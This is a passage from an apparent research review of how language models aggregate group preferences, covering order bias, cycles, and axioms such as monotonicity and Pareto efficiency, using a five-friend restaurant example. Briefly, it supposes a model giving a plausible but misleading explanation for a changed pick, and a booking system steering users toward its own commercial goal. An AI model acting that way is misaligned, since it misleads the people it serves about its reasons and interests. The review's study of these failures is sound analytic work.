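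Seven is probably an undercount. Suttle and Lillis tested whether s differs from one half as if all 232 verdicts were independent. But when the winner stays the same after the order is swapped, the pair contributes one verdict for each position, so only the changed verdicts carry information about bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly missed their threshold, yet 18 of its 21 changes favoured the second party. If changes were equally likely to favour either party, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 attempts. This calculation is weaker because the trials reuse 15 cases, but the lean is hard to dismiss.

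The evidence that order causes the changes is weaker for the steadier models. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge gave its most common verdict when it saw no arguments, rather than repeating the identical prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its shorter thinking budget, did so 89 percent of the time, which implies that two such runs disagree 11 to 20 percent of the time. Its reversal rate of 11.2 percent is no higher than that. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with longer thinking, the same calculation gives 3 to 6 percent, far below its reversal rate of 18.1 percent.

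### Two roles with equal authority

Voter order appears to matter much less in an experiment on conflicting instructions, although averaging hides a good part of the effect. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and mid-sized models to play two opposed roles at once, such as a buyer and a seller, without saying which should prevail. They tested eight such pairs. A separate model scored every answer from −2 (entirely the pair's first-named role, such as the buyer) to +2 (entirely the other).

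Swapping the order of the roles moved the average score by only 0.105 and barely changed the form of the answers. Lee and colleagues sorted the answers into types, such as taking one side, compromising, or answering for each role in turn. About 4 percent of answers would have to change type for the two orders to produce the same mix of types. The figure was 28 percent between different ways of framing the double role and 3 percent between paraphrases of one framing.

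The average shift of 0.105 is small partly because the pairs moved in opposite directions. The role that came first gained 0.83 points in the buyer and seller pair and 0.64 in the risk-taker and risk-avoider pair, but lost 0.32 in the conservative and progressive pair. Ignoring direction, the average shift across the eight pairs was 0.34, more than three times as large. Each pair's scores are based on up to 900 answers per order, so noise is unlikely to explain the largest shifts.

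This task should also show smaller order effects than judging. A model playing two roles can compromise, and 30 percent of the answers were compromises, whereas a judge has to name one party. A slight lean toward one side can decide a forced choice but barely change a score. Average scores also hide instability, because answers that switch sides at random cancel out. If Suttle and Lillis had reported only GPT-5 nano's share of verdicts for the first party, the model would have looked perfectly balanced in the court experiment.

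The effect of order depended on how the prompt described the two roles. Swapping the order of the buyer and seller moved the average by 0.30 when the prompt said "both a buyer and a seller" and then described them, but by 0.025 when each role had its own labelled description. Separating ballots clearly may therefore reduce the effect of voter order, although nobody has tested this on groups.

### Position and names on the menu

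Models also favour options for their position in the prompt and for their names when the options otherwise differ little. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked models which of two numbers, baby names or fictional cities they preferred. They presented 200 pairs of each kind in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question, for 20,000 comparisons per model and kind. A model that ignored position would pick the first-listed item in half of the comparisons.

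| Item presented first wins (%) | Numbers | Names | Cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 52 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 51 | 47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 | 82 | 51 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48 | 51 | 39 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57 | 57 | not reported |

Claude Haiku 4.5's 82 percent means that swapping two baby names changed its choice in at least 64 percent of comparisons. The figure was the same at temperature 0.1, so random sampling doesn't explain it. But the model showed almost no position preference for cities and leaned towards the second party in the court cases. Because the bias varies by task, a tester can't measure it once and correct for it everywhere.

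The name study described earlier also found an order effect, with position outweighing gender and age. Both studies involve options that are about equally good, unlike the exam questions on which Park and Lee found no measurable order effect for gpt-6.1-sol.

Alphabetical order mattered less than position. The alphabetically earlier name won 59 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's comparisons and 50 to 55 percent of the other models', a range the study couldn't distinguish from chance. Other features of a name had stronger effects. Names that start with a vowel beat names that don't in 60 to 76 percent of comparisons, and shorter city names won 57 to 61 percent. Models can therefore favor a restaurant for its name even when the name is invented, so a tester should rotate the names among the restaurants. Blumer and colleagues didn't label the options with letters such as A and B, so their results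 don't show whether models prefer particular letters.

Small changes to the question altered these preferences. When the question was "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the alphabetically earlier name or city, presumably because it took "first" to mean first in a list. Other differences have no obvious explanation. Commands such as "Please indicate which…" tended to strengthen its preference for the item presented first, while questions with an inserted phrase, such as "in your opinion", seemed to favour the second. Gemini 3 Flash showed no detectable sensitivity to wording on numbers or names.

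### When order sways the voters themselves

Even an aggregator that treats its ballots perfectly can produce a result that depends on how the options were presented, if the presentation influenced the ballots. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) studies this for approval ballots, on which each voter marks any number of options as acceptable. In its model, voters see the options one at a time and approve an option only if they find it acceptable and prefer it to everything they have already seen. The best option so far acts as an anchor, a reference point that makes later ones look worse.

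Suppose the five friends find all three restaurants acceptable, and the restaurant with the most approvals wins. If the menu lists R first, then G, then B, Ana and Bob approve only R because they don't consider G or B better. Carla, Dario and Eve approve R, skip G and then approve B. The table shows the approvals under three menus.

| Menu order | R | G | B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
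| R, G, B | 5 | 0 | 3 | R |
| B, R, G | 2 | 0 | 5 | B |
| G, B, R | 2 | 5 | 3 | G |

Whichever restaurant comes first gets all five approvals because the friends have nothing to compare it with. With the last menu, they choose G, although they all prefer R. Approval voting satisfies anonymity and neutrality, so auditing the aggregator with fixed ballots would reveal no problem.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule anchor-proof if its winners never depend on the presentation order. They prove that only constant rules, which return the same result whatever the ballots contain, are anchor-proof. Any other rule has some profile where changing one voter's ballot changes the result. That voter can have preferences that produce either ballot, depending on which options come first, so a single biased voter is enough to make the result depend on the order.

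For some profiles, order still makes no difference. When one option has the most first choices, order cannot affect the result of approval voting exactly when those first choices outnumber the voters who accept any one other option. The published condition also requires that nobody else accept the leader, which is unnecessary when there is only one leader. If the friends accept only their favourites, B wins by 3 to 2 under every menu. If Carla also accepts R, three people accept it, and showing her R before B produces a tie.

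The nomination rule returns every option that at least one voter approves. It is stable exactly when every acceptable option is somebody's first choice. For the friends, it is stable only if nobody finds G acceptable. The rule then returns both R and B, so they still have to choose.

The model makes a strong assumption, since real voters may well approve a second-best option after seeing a better one. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite evidence of milder effects, including a study in which interviewers rated candidates lower when they also saw stronger ones. The theorem also covers only approval ballots. In the model, order changes what people approve but not how they rank the options, so a rule that uses complete rankings avoids the problem by assumption. If language models cast the ballots, their own preferences for options in certain positions could distort rankings too.

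Whoever sets the order of the menu could exploit anchoring. Under approval voting, a planner who knows nothing about the voters has no safe order, meaning one that never gives the planner a worse result than another order would. But a little information can make an order safe. If the planner knows only that all five friends accept R and that four accept each of the other restaurants, showing everyone R first guarantees that R wins. A chatbot that collects the friends' views before presenting the menu could easily know this much.

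## Do a model's pairwise judgments form a consistent ranking?

A model's pairwise judgments often don't form a consistent ranking. When language models compare items two at a time, they sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In three studies that counted such cycles, 2 to 23 percent of triples were cyclic, depending on the model and on how similar the items were. The models compared texts, films or people who need urgent help, and the prompts contained no ballots, so these studies are only indirect evidence of how a model would compare restaurants for five friends.

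Pairwise comparison is a popular way to get a ranking from a model because each prompt contains only two options. It also matches Condorcet's method, which compares options in head-to-head votes.

### Cycles among voters and cycles in the model

A model that reports a cycle may have counted correctly, because the cycle can come from the voters themselves. In the earlier example, majorities of Ana, Bob and Carla preferred R to B, B to G and G to R.

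The full group of five friends has no cycle, since B beats both R and G, and R beats G. Suppose a model compares the restaurants in three separate prompts and gets only B against G wrong. It then reports B over R, R over G and G over B. Each restaurant has one win and one loss, so the three answers don't identify B as the Condorcet winner.

The final choice depends on the procedure. In a knockout, the model compares two restaurants first, then compares the winner with the third. With this cycle, the restaurant left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever sets the order of comparisons determines the choice.

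A mistake on B against R would be harder to notice. The model would report R over B, R over G and B over G, which is a consistent ranking even though the majority prefers B to R. The absence of cycles therefore doesn't prove that a model has counted the votes correctly. To be sure that a cycle is the model's error, a tester should use profiles whose majority preferences contain no cycles.

A model can also produce a cycle without miscounting. Take options C and D from Du's printed profile and add an option F:

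| | C | D | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First user | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Second user | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Lowest | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a model picks the option with the higher sum, unless the sums are within one point of each other, in which case it picks the option whose lowest rating is higher. This reasonable-sounding rule produces a cycle, because it picks C over D on the sum, then D over F and F over C on the lowest rating. Majority voting can't cause this cycle, since the two users rank the options in opposite orders and every head-to-head vote is a tie. Du found that models sometimes choose the additive winner and sometimes the least-misery winner, which makes a rule like this plausible, but no study in this report has tested for it.

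### Counting cyclic triples

In 1940, the statisticians M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith published a way to score a judge by counting cycles. The judge compares every pair among n items without ties, and s_i is the number of comparisons that item i wins. If three items don't form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. Item i beats both others in C(s_i, 2) triples, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the number of cyclic ones:

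d = C(n, 3) − Σ C(s_i, 2).

For odd n, d can be at most (n³ − n)/24, which gives the coefficient

1 − 24d/(n³ − n).

The coefficient of consistency equals 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible. Its formula uses n³ − n when n is odd and n³ − 4n when n is even. The coefficient is unrelated to the consistency axiom for merged groups.

Suppose a model compares every pair of five restaurants, V, W, X, Y and Z, which win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. There are C(5, 3) = 10 triples. In 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 of them, one restaurant beats the other two. The other 3 are cycles, so d = 3 and the coefficient is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4.

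A single wrong answer can produce this low score. If the group's true order is V, W, X, Y, Z and the model's only mistake is to pick Z over V, the restaurants win exactly 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Each of the three restaurants between V and Z forms a cycle with them. V beats every other restaurant in the real votes but only ties with W for the most wins in the model's answers. If the model had instead picked W over V, there would be no cycle and the coefficient would be 1, but V would still lose first place to W. A single mistake therefore lowers the coefficient more when the two items are further apart in the true order, and not at all when they are neighbours.

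The coefficient also depends on the number of items. If a judge tosses a coin for every pair, a quarter of all triples are cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible results for three items are cycles. The average coefficient is then 0.5 with five items but only about 0.09 with 30. The share of cyclic triples is easier to compare across lists of different lengths.

### How often models produce cycles

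Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo decide which of two answers better followed an instruction. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that includes coding problems and information-seeking tasks, and 20 language models wrote the answers. The researchers compared answers from three of the 20 models at a time, in four different combinations, and showed the judges each pair in both orders.

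GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed a cycle on 4.0 percent of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5 percent when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed a cycle on 21 to 23 percent of instructions in all four combinations, a little below the 25 percent expected if each judgment were a coin toss.

Position bias explains some of these cycles. On over 96 percent of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences depended on which answer came first. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where answer order did not affect any of its preferences.

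When Xu and colleagues averaged each pair's results over all instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle. The five friends can't average this way because they have only one dinner to decide. The averages also weren't fully consistent. The researchers ranked the models by their win rates against one fixed opponent, repeated this with each model as the opponent, and found that only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout.

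Cycles matter more when the items are people competing for help. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open models compare households seeking homeless services in St. Louis (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people) and 500 patients arriving at an emergency department. Each model compared a random 40 percent of the pairs in each group, then did the same with a new random sample. The researchers built a ranking from each sample.

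The table shows the average Kendall–Smith coefficient and the agreement between the two rankings for three of the groups. Agreement is the share of pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely.

| | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Families, coefficient | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Families, agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
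| Young people, coefficient | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Young people, agreement | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Patients, coefficient | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Patients, agreement | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With this many items, the share of cyclic triples is about a quarter of 1 minus the coefficient, so roughly 2 to 5 percent of triples were cyclic. These small models were more consistent than GPT-4-Turbo was on answers of similar quality, perhaps because the households and patients differed more from one another than the answers did.

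A judge can score well on one measure and badly on the other. One that followed a new random ranking in each run would have a coefficient of 1 but no agreement between runs, while one that always repeated the same cycle would have perfect agreement. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that no model is best on both measures, because Llama has the fewest cycles and Qwen the highest agreement. But among the groups in the table, only the families show a sizeable trade-off. For patients, all three models' agreement scores are within 0.003 of each other, and for young people Qwen leads Llama by only 0.001.

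The researchers also found that the share of cyclic triples hardly changed in smaller random samples of households or patients. This would happen with any judge, since a random sample contains, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full list. So it isn't evidence for their claim that the models' mistakes depart from the standard pattern, in which a judge mostly confuses items that are close in rank. Their advice is sound for the same reason. Before ranking hundreds of people, they recommend comparing all 435 pairs among 30 of them and checking the coefficient.

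Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, used MovieLens ratings to test four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini) as film recommenders for individuals, not groups. The models violated transitivity in 5 to 13 percent of cases, independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30 to 59 percent, and Sen's alpha in 37 to 65 percent. Sen's alpha requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed.

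Models violated transitivity 5 to 13 percent of the time and alpha 37 to 65 percent of the time, partly because alpha is easier to violate by chance. A recommender that chose at random would violate transitivity a quarter of the time, but it would violate alpha at least half the time, because it would have only a 50 percent chance of repeating its choice even from a menu of two. Some models therefore did little better than chance on alpha. Arrow's theorem does not justify these violations, because the models had only one person's taste to satisfy.

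### One noisy ranking or several coherent ones?

Cycles may come from a model that has one ranking and makes random mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard description of such a judge. It gives each item a score θ, and item i beats item j with probability

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this explanation on seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

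If each item has one score and random errors are independent, then when A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.6, A must beat C with probability at least 0.7. The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of this minimum and compared the shortfall with what a single noisy ranking would produce. They rejected the single ranking for nearly every combination of model and task, including when they held the wording and order fixed. The excess over the shortfall expected from a single ranking varied widely. With wording and order fixed, it was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

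They propose that a model mixes several coherent rankings and uses one or another on each run. Suppose a model follows each of these three rankings in a third of its runs:

| | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | R | G | B |
| 2nd | B | R | G |
| 3rd | G | B | R |

These are the rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla in the example with a real majority cycle, so over many runs the model picks R over B, B over G and G over R, each by 2 to 1. But here all three rankings come from the model doing the aggregating, so the cycle appears even if the actual voters' majority preferences have none.

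Repeating the questions helps to distinguish this mixture from random mistakes. If the model picks a new ranking for each prompt, single answers to the three pairs form a cycle one time in three, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, but the majority answers over many runs almost always form a cycle. A model that has one ranking and compares each pair correctly 80 percent of the time produces a cycle in 16 percent of single runs, and the chance that its majority answers form a cycle falls towards zero as the number of runs grows. A mixture of only two rankings cannot produce a majority cycle, because the majority answers match the more frequent ranking on every pair where the two differ.

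On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture outperformed a single ranking most on the runaway car and half-lives, and by little or nothing on jokes and cities. The paper suggests that the extra rankings on the moral questions represent different values, but this isn't clear, because extra rankings also appeared on questions of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in population in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one.

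The number of rankings is also uncertain. The researchers allowed up to five, and the fit suggested nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway car and for OLMo 3 7B on cities. But on simulated data, their method recovered up to four rankings well and became unreliable at five. They also acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like several rankings.

### Repairs and what they cost

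Changing the prompt has helped little. Xu and colleagues found that giving the judge a checklist slightly reduced cycles. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and letting it declare ties made both worse.

Another option is to ask for the whole ranking at once, since a single ranking can't contain a cycle. But this hides the contradictions without resolving them, and it makes each prompt longer. Pokharel and colleagues chose pairwise comparison partly because models' rankings are sensitive to the length and order of the list.

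A program can also apply the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the cyclic answers. For the five restaurants with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the ranking V, W, X, Y, Z contradicts only the answer that put Z over V. Every other ranking contradicts more answers, so V wins.

The same approach can use the strength of each result. Suppose that, over many runs, the model picks B over R 80 percent of the time, R over G 99 percent and G over B 55 percent. Ignoring the weakest result, G over B, leaves the ranking B, R, G, which puts the friends' Condorcet winner back in first place. If the three results were equally strong, there would be no reason to ignore one rather than another.

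No known method finds the best ranking of a long list quickly for every set of results. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a fast exact method for a special case, in which each option has two numbers, x and y, and the logarithm of the odds that i beats j is xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. If y is 1 for every option, this is the difference between their x values and cycles can't occur, but they can with other values of y.

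They tested the method on 3,600 sets of results, each covering seven language models of similar quality. Another model had scored the seven models' answers to five questions, and each question counted as one vote on every pair of models. In 34.7 percent of the sets, the majorities formed a cycle. These cycles come from combining votes across questions, so the figure can't be compared with the rates at which models contradict themselves. On the cyclic sets, the method fell short of the best possible ranking by 5.5 percent of the total strength of the results, against 9.9 percent for the Borda rule. Over all 3,600 sets, counting each model's head-to-head wins did slightly better than the new method.

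For a few friends, this computation is trivial. Even an exhaustive check of 18 options took Liu and colleagues less than half a second. Most of the computation is in running the model, since 18 options form 153 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders takes 306 prompts before any repeats. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that matches a new item only against opponents of similar strength, which reduces the comparisons for the last of 20 items from 19 to 5 and gives nearly the same ranking.

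Their main fix is to compare every pair and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised agreement with human rankings, measured by Kendall's correlation, from 82.1 to 86.3 percent after a correction for answer length. For group choices, though, it changes the voting rule, because Bradley–Terry ranks items by their total wins, as Borda does, when every pair has the same number of comparisons. If a model's answers over many runs matched the five friends' votes, R would have the most wins, and the fitted ranking would put R first even though B is the Condorcet winner.

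Developers can also change the model itself by filtering its training data. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the judgments of a large one, Qwen2.5-Max. For each question, they found groups of answers whose judgments formed cycles, ordered each group by wins and deleted the judgments that disagreed with this order, about 20 percent of the data. The share of answers in cyclic groups fell from 64.3 percent for a small model trained on all the data to 50.5 percent for one trained on the filtered data. Randomly deleting the same amount brought little improvement.

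These percentages are much higher than the other studies' because they count answers, not triples. A single cycle through all seven answers to a question puts them all in a cyclic group. The filter improved agreement with human judges by only 0.6 percentage points. It needs 182 judgments per question to compare 14 answers in both orders, and only someone who can retrain the model can use it. If the cycles come from several coherent rankings, the filter may remove judgments that reflect a legitimate minority view.

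## Does a model respect unanimity and added support?

Experiments suggest that models usually avoid an option when everyone prefers another, and that an answer becomes more likely to win as it gains supporters. But the evidence is thin, and no published study appears to have tested monotonicity or consistency on a model that chooses a winner from people's ballots. Bachmann and colleagues measure violation rates for several other axioms but leave these two to future work.

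### Respected voting rules fail these tests too

Instant runoff, which many governments use for elections, violates monotonicity. Each ballot counts for its highest remaining option, and the option with the fewest votes drops out until one has a majority. Suppose 17 people rank restaurants A, B and C:

| Voters | Original ranking | New ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | A, B, C | unchanged |
| 5 | C, A, B | unchanged |
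| 4 | B, C, A | unchanged |
| 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |

With the original rankings, A and B have six first choices each and C has five, so C drops out. Its five ballots pass to A, which wins by 11 to 6. Then the last two voters move A to first place. A now has eight first choices, C has five and B has four. B drops out, its four ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8.

A loses because B lost two votes and dropped out instead of C. If two new voters had joined with the ranking A, B, C and nobody had changed their ballot, C would have dropped out as before and A would have won by 13 to 6. Changed ballots and extra ballots therefore need separate tests. The maximal lottery, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend for training chatbots, also violates monotonicity, according to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*.

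A knockout vote can violate Pareto efficiency even when every vote is counted correctly. For example, say a fourth restaurant, T, is added and the three friends vote in a knockout. From best to worst, Ana ranks the restaurants B, R, T, G, Bob ranks them G, B, R, T, and Carla ranks them R, T, G, B. B beats R, then G beats B, then T beats G, each by 2 to 1. The friends go to T, although all three prefer R to T. A model that runs the same knockout can also choose T, even if it gets every comparison right.

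*Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) justifies consistency on the grounds that an option that is best for each of two separate groups should be best for both together. Scoring rules, the family that Young's theorem characterizes, satisfy consistency because an option's points in the merged group are the sum of its points in the two groups.

Rules that always choose the Condorcet winner violate consistency because merging two groups can reverse a head-to-head result. Suppose the five friends, whose Condorcet winner is B, meet six colleagues. Two colleagues rank the restaurants R > B > G, two rank them G > R > B, and two rank them B > G > R. Among the colleagues, R beats B, B beats G and G beats R, each by 4 to 2, so the Condorcet requirement doesn't settle their choice.

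If the rule picks B for the colleagues, consistency requires B for all eleven people. But among the eleven, R beats B by 6 to 5 and G by 7 to 4, so the rule must pick R. If the rule picks R or G for the colleagues instead, renaming the five friends' restaurants produces the same conflict. The Borda rule avoids this conflict because the colleagues give each restaurant 6 points, and R wins among both the five and the eleven. A model that violates consistency here may have counted the majorities correctly.

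### Do models choose dominated options?

Du's experiment gives the best evidence on Pareto efficiency with several people's ratings. At most 2.5 percent of its recommendations matched neither the additive nor the least-misery winner. That figure is an upper limit on violations, because an option can match neither winner without being Pareto-dominated. One such option is F, which was added to Du's C and D in the earlier cycle example. Neither C nor D dominates F, because the first user prefers F to C and the second prefers F to D.

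Dividing several items among people is a harder test, since a model can make everyone worse off by leaving something out. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in ten problems, 100 times each. One of their own examples shows the difficulty:

| Value to | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
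| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

If the first person gets item 1 and the second gets item 2, neither envies the other. Item 3 is left over, and giving it to either person would help that person and harm nobody, so throwing it away violates Pareto efficiency. But whoever doesn't get it would envy the other. In two problems built around this conflict, all four models chose to discard an item, as did people given the same problems in an earlier study.

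Apart from such cases, the models mostly constructed efficient divisions. But when Hosseini and Khanna gave them ready-made divisions to choose from, GPT-4o picked the one with exactly equal totals in more than 60 percent of its answers on each of five menus, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 70 percent on all but one. In the example above, the equal division gives item 3 to the first person and item 1 to the second, for totals of 35 each. Giving item 1 to the first and item 2 to the second would raise their totals to 45 and 40.

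A model that chooses an inefficient division from a menu violates Pareto efficiency within that menu only if the menu also includes a division that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The prompt asked for the fairest division, so preferring equality is a reasonable reading of it. These models date from 2024, and choosing a restaurant for a group doesn't involve dividing anything. The comparable mistake would be to pick, when asked to be fair, a restaurant that all three diners rate 4 over one they rate 5, 6 and 7.

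### When someone changes their mind or joins late

A tester can check monotonicity and consistency by changing the ballots after the model has made a recommendation. Preferences also change during ordinary use. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes group chats in which a model could infer members' evolving preferences and summarise the state of the decision.

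Suppose the model has recommended R to the five friends, and then one new message arrives. Farid is a possible sixth member.

| New message | What the next recommendation should be |
| --- | --- |
| Eve moves R up and changes nothing else | R, by monotonicity |
| Farid joins and ranks R first | R, by participation |
| Farid joins and ranks the restaurants B, R, G | R or B, by participation |
| Eve says that her ranking hasn't changed | R, because the ballots are the same |

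Participation rules out G in the third case because Farid would have preferred the result if he had stayed silent. The second case also tests consistency, as long as the model recommends R when Farid asks alone, because the five friends and Farid are then two groups that both got R. Instant runoff always passes this check because Farid's ballot counts only for R in every round.

A breach could look reasonable in conversation. Eve writes that she has looked at the menu again and R is now her favourite. The model thanks her and recommends B, explaining that Eve seems flexible and B would please Carla and Dario. R has lost because Eve came to like it more. A model could do this if it treats every new message as a request for a new recommendation, or if the message makes it switch rules.

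A newcomer can also lose out for a commercial reason. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system may use people's stated preferences to advance its own objective. For example, a booking service that learns Farid will pay more could move the group to an expensive restaurant he likes less than R.

The message in which Eve changes nothing shows how often the recommendation changes by chance. If the model still recommends R in 90 of 100 conversations after that message but in only 75 of 100 after Eve moves R up, the extra support has lowered R's chances by 15 percentage points, more than sampling error would normally produce.

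A model that can see its earlier recommendation may repeat it, which would pass every case in the table. The tester should therefore also run each revised profile in a fresh conversation. The tester can also have all five friends move B to the top, since unanimity then requires the model to switch to B.

Most test cases should be close votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews neural networks trained to imitate voting rules and warns that they may not satisfy the axioms of the rules they imitate. Many axioms matter only in rare profiles, which the training examples may not include, and small changes near the boundary between two winners can flip the result. In the runoff example, the two changed ballots matter only because B and C are nearly tied in first choices. Randomly generated ballots would seldom expose this problem.

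### How one model condenses five peers' answers

More support for an answer usually makes a model more likely to choose it, at least on questions that have right answers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one model a question and five other models' answers, each with a short argument, and asked for a final answer. They told anywhere from zero to all five of those other models to argue for the same wrong answer.

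The table shows how often the final answer was right on questions about race and ethnicity from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. The text contains the answer in the clear questions but not in the ambiguous ones, where the right response is "unknown". The peers were GPT-4o in every row.

| Right answers (%) by number of wrong peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
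| GPT-4o, ambiguous | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 88.2 | 47.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o, clear | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 79.2 | 59.7 | 51.6 |
| o4-mini, ambiguous | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 66.8 | 54.7 | 27.8 |
| o4-mini, clear | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 88.4 | 82.6 | 71.7 |

Accuracy barely changed until the wrong peers were in the majority, then fell with each one added. Monotonicity requires a change in this direction, but averages can't establish that a model is monotonic. The model may have accepted the wrong answer from three peers and rejected it from four on some questions, and done the reverse on others. A proper test would track each question as supporters are added and count how often a winning answer then loses.

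In the last column, all five peers agreed, yet GPT-4o gave a different answer to about half of the clear questions. This is a good result here, because the model could read the question and see that the peers were wrong. If the peers' answers were ballots, it would be a serious failure of unanimity, because preferences have no such right answer. If five friends all want R and a model chooses B because it thinks B is better, it is in effect giving its own preference more weight than all of theirs.

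The length of a peer's argument also affected accuracy. One experiment lengthened a single wrong peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs and kept the others short. This lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, by about 3 to 4 percentage points on the bias questions. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on the clear questions and almost nothing on the ambiguous ones.

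Peers that ran on a stronger model were often more persuasive. With three wrong peers, Qwen2.5 7B got 75 percent of the bias questions right when the peers ran on the same model and 67 percent when they ran on GPT-4o. Telling the wrong peers to stress their credentials, logic or emotion lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on the ambiguous questions by up to 7 points. The same instructions sometimes raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy, so they could also make the wrong answer less persuasive.

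A longer or better argument is a legitimate reason to change one's mind about a fact, but a weaker reason to give Bob's preference for R more weight than Carla's for B, unless the length reflects how much Bob cares. The design would be easy to adapt to preferences. Five people would each name a restaurant and give a reason, and the tester would vary how many name R. The model should always choose R when all five do, and the probability that it chooses R should never fall as R gains supporters.

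### Reward models can fail by proof

Some methods of training chatbots can violate unanimity. Developers often ask many people which of two answers they prefer, then use the pooled comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They proved that a wide class of fitting methods, including the standard Bradley–Terry fit, can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

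In their proof, answer c has features (0, 0), and answer c′ has features (−ε, δε), where ε and δ are small positive numbers. Everyone prefers c′. With weights θ₁ and θ₂ on the two features, c scores 0 and c′ scores

ε(δθ₂ − θ₁).

The majority's preferences among the other answers force θ₁ to be positive. For a small enough δ, the score of c′ is then negative, so c ranks above c′. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the same fit also fails to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, although some choice of weights would produce it.

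The Pareto failure comes from restricting the score to a weighted sum. Without that restriction, the Bradley–Terry fit matches the Borda rule, as noted earlier, and so satisfies Pareto efficiency. Within the restriction, Ge and colleagues constructed a rule that satisfies Pareto efficiency and a form of monotonicity for winners. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead imposes Pareto efficiency and three majority axioms as constraints on the reward model.

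These proofs concern training, so they can't show whether a trained model, given five friends' ballots in its prompt, will choose one restaurant when all five prefer another.

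## Does a model's stated reason match how it chose?

A model's stated reason is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. The main evidence on groups comes from four small models. Their explanations mostly described averaging the ratings, but averaging doesn't fully account for the lists they produced. The evidence on larger models comes from other tasks, such as judging texts or predicting a patient's illness.

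### Checking the stated rule against the pick

Most explanations of a group choice name a rule or hint at one. A tester can compute that rule's winner from the ballots and compare it with the model's pick. In the five friends' ratings, B has 36 points, R has 30 and G has 11. If the model says it picked R because "it has the highest total rating", the explanation contradicts the ballots. If it says it picked R because nobody rates it very low, the explanation fits the least-misery rule, which picks R. If it says R is "the most popular choice", the tester can't compute a winner without guessing what "popular" means, and should count the explanation as uncheckable, not as a pass.

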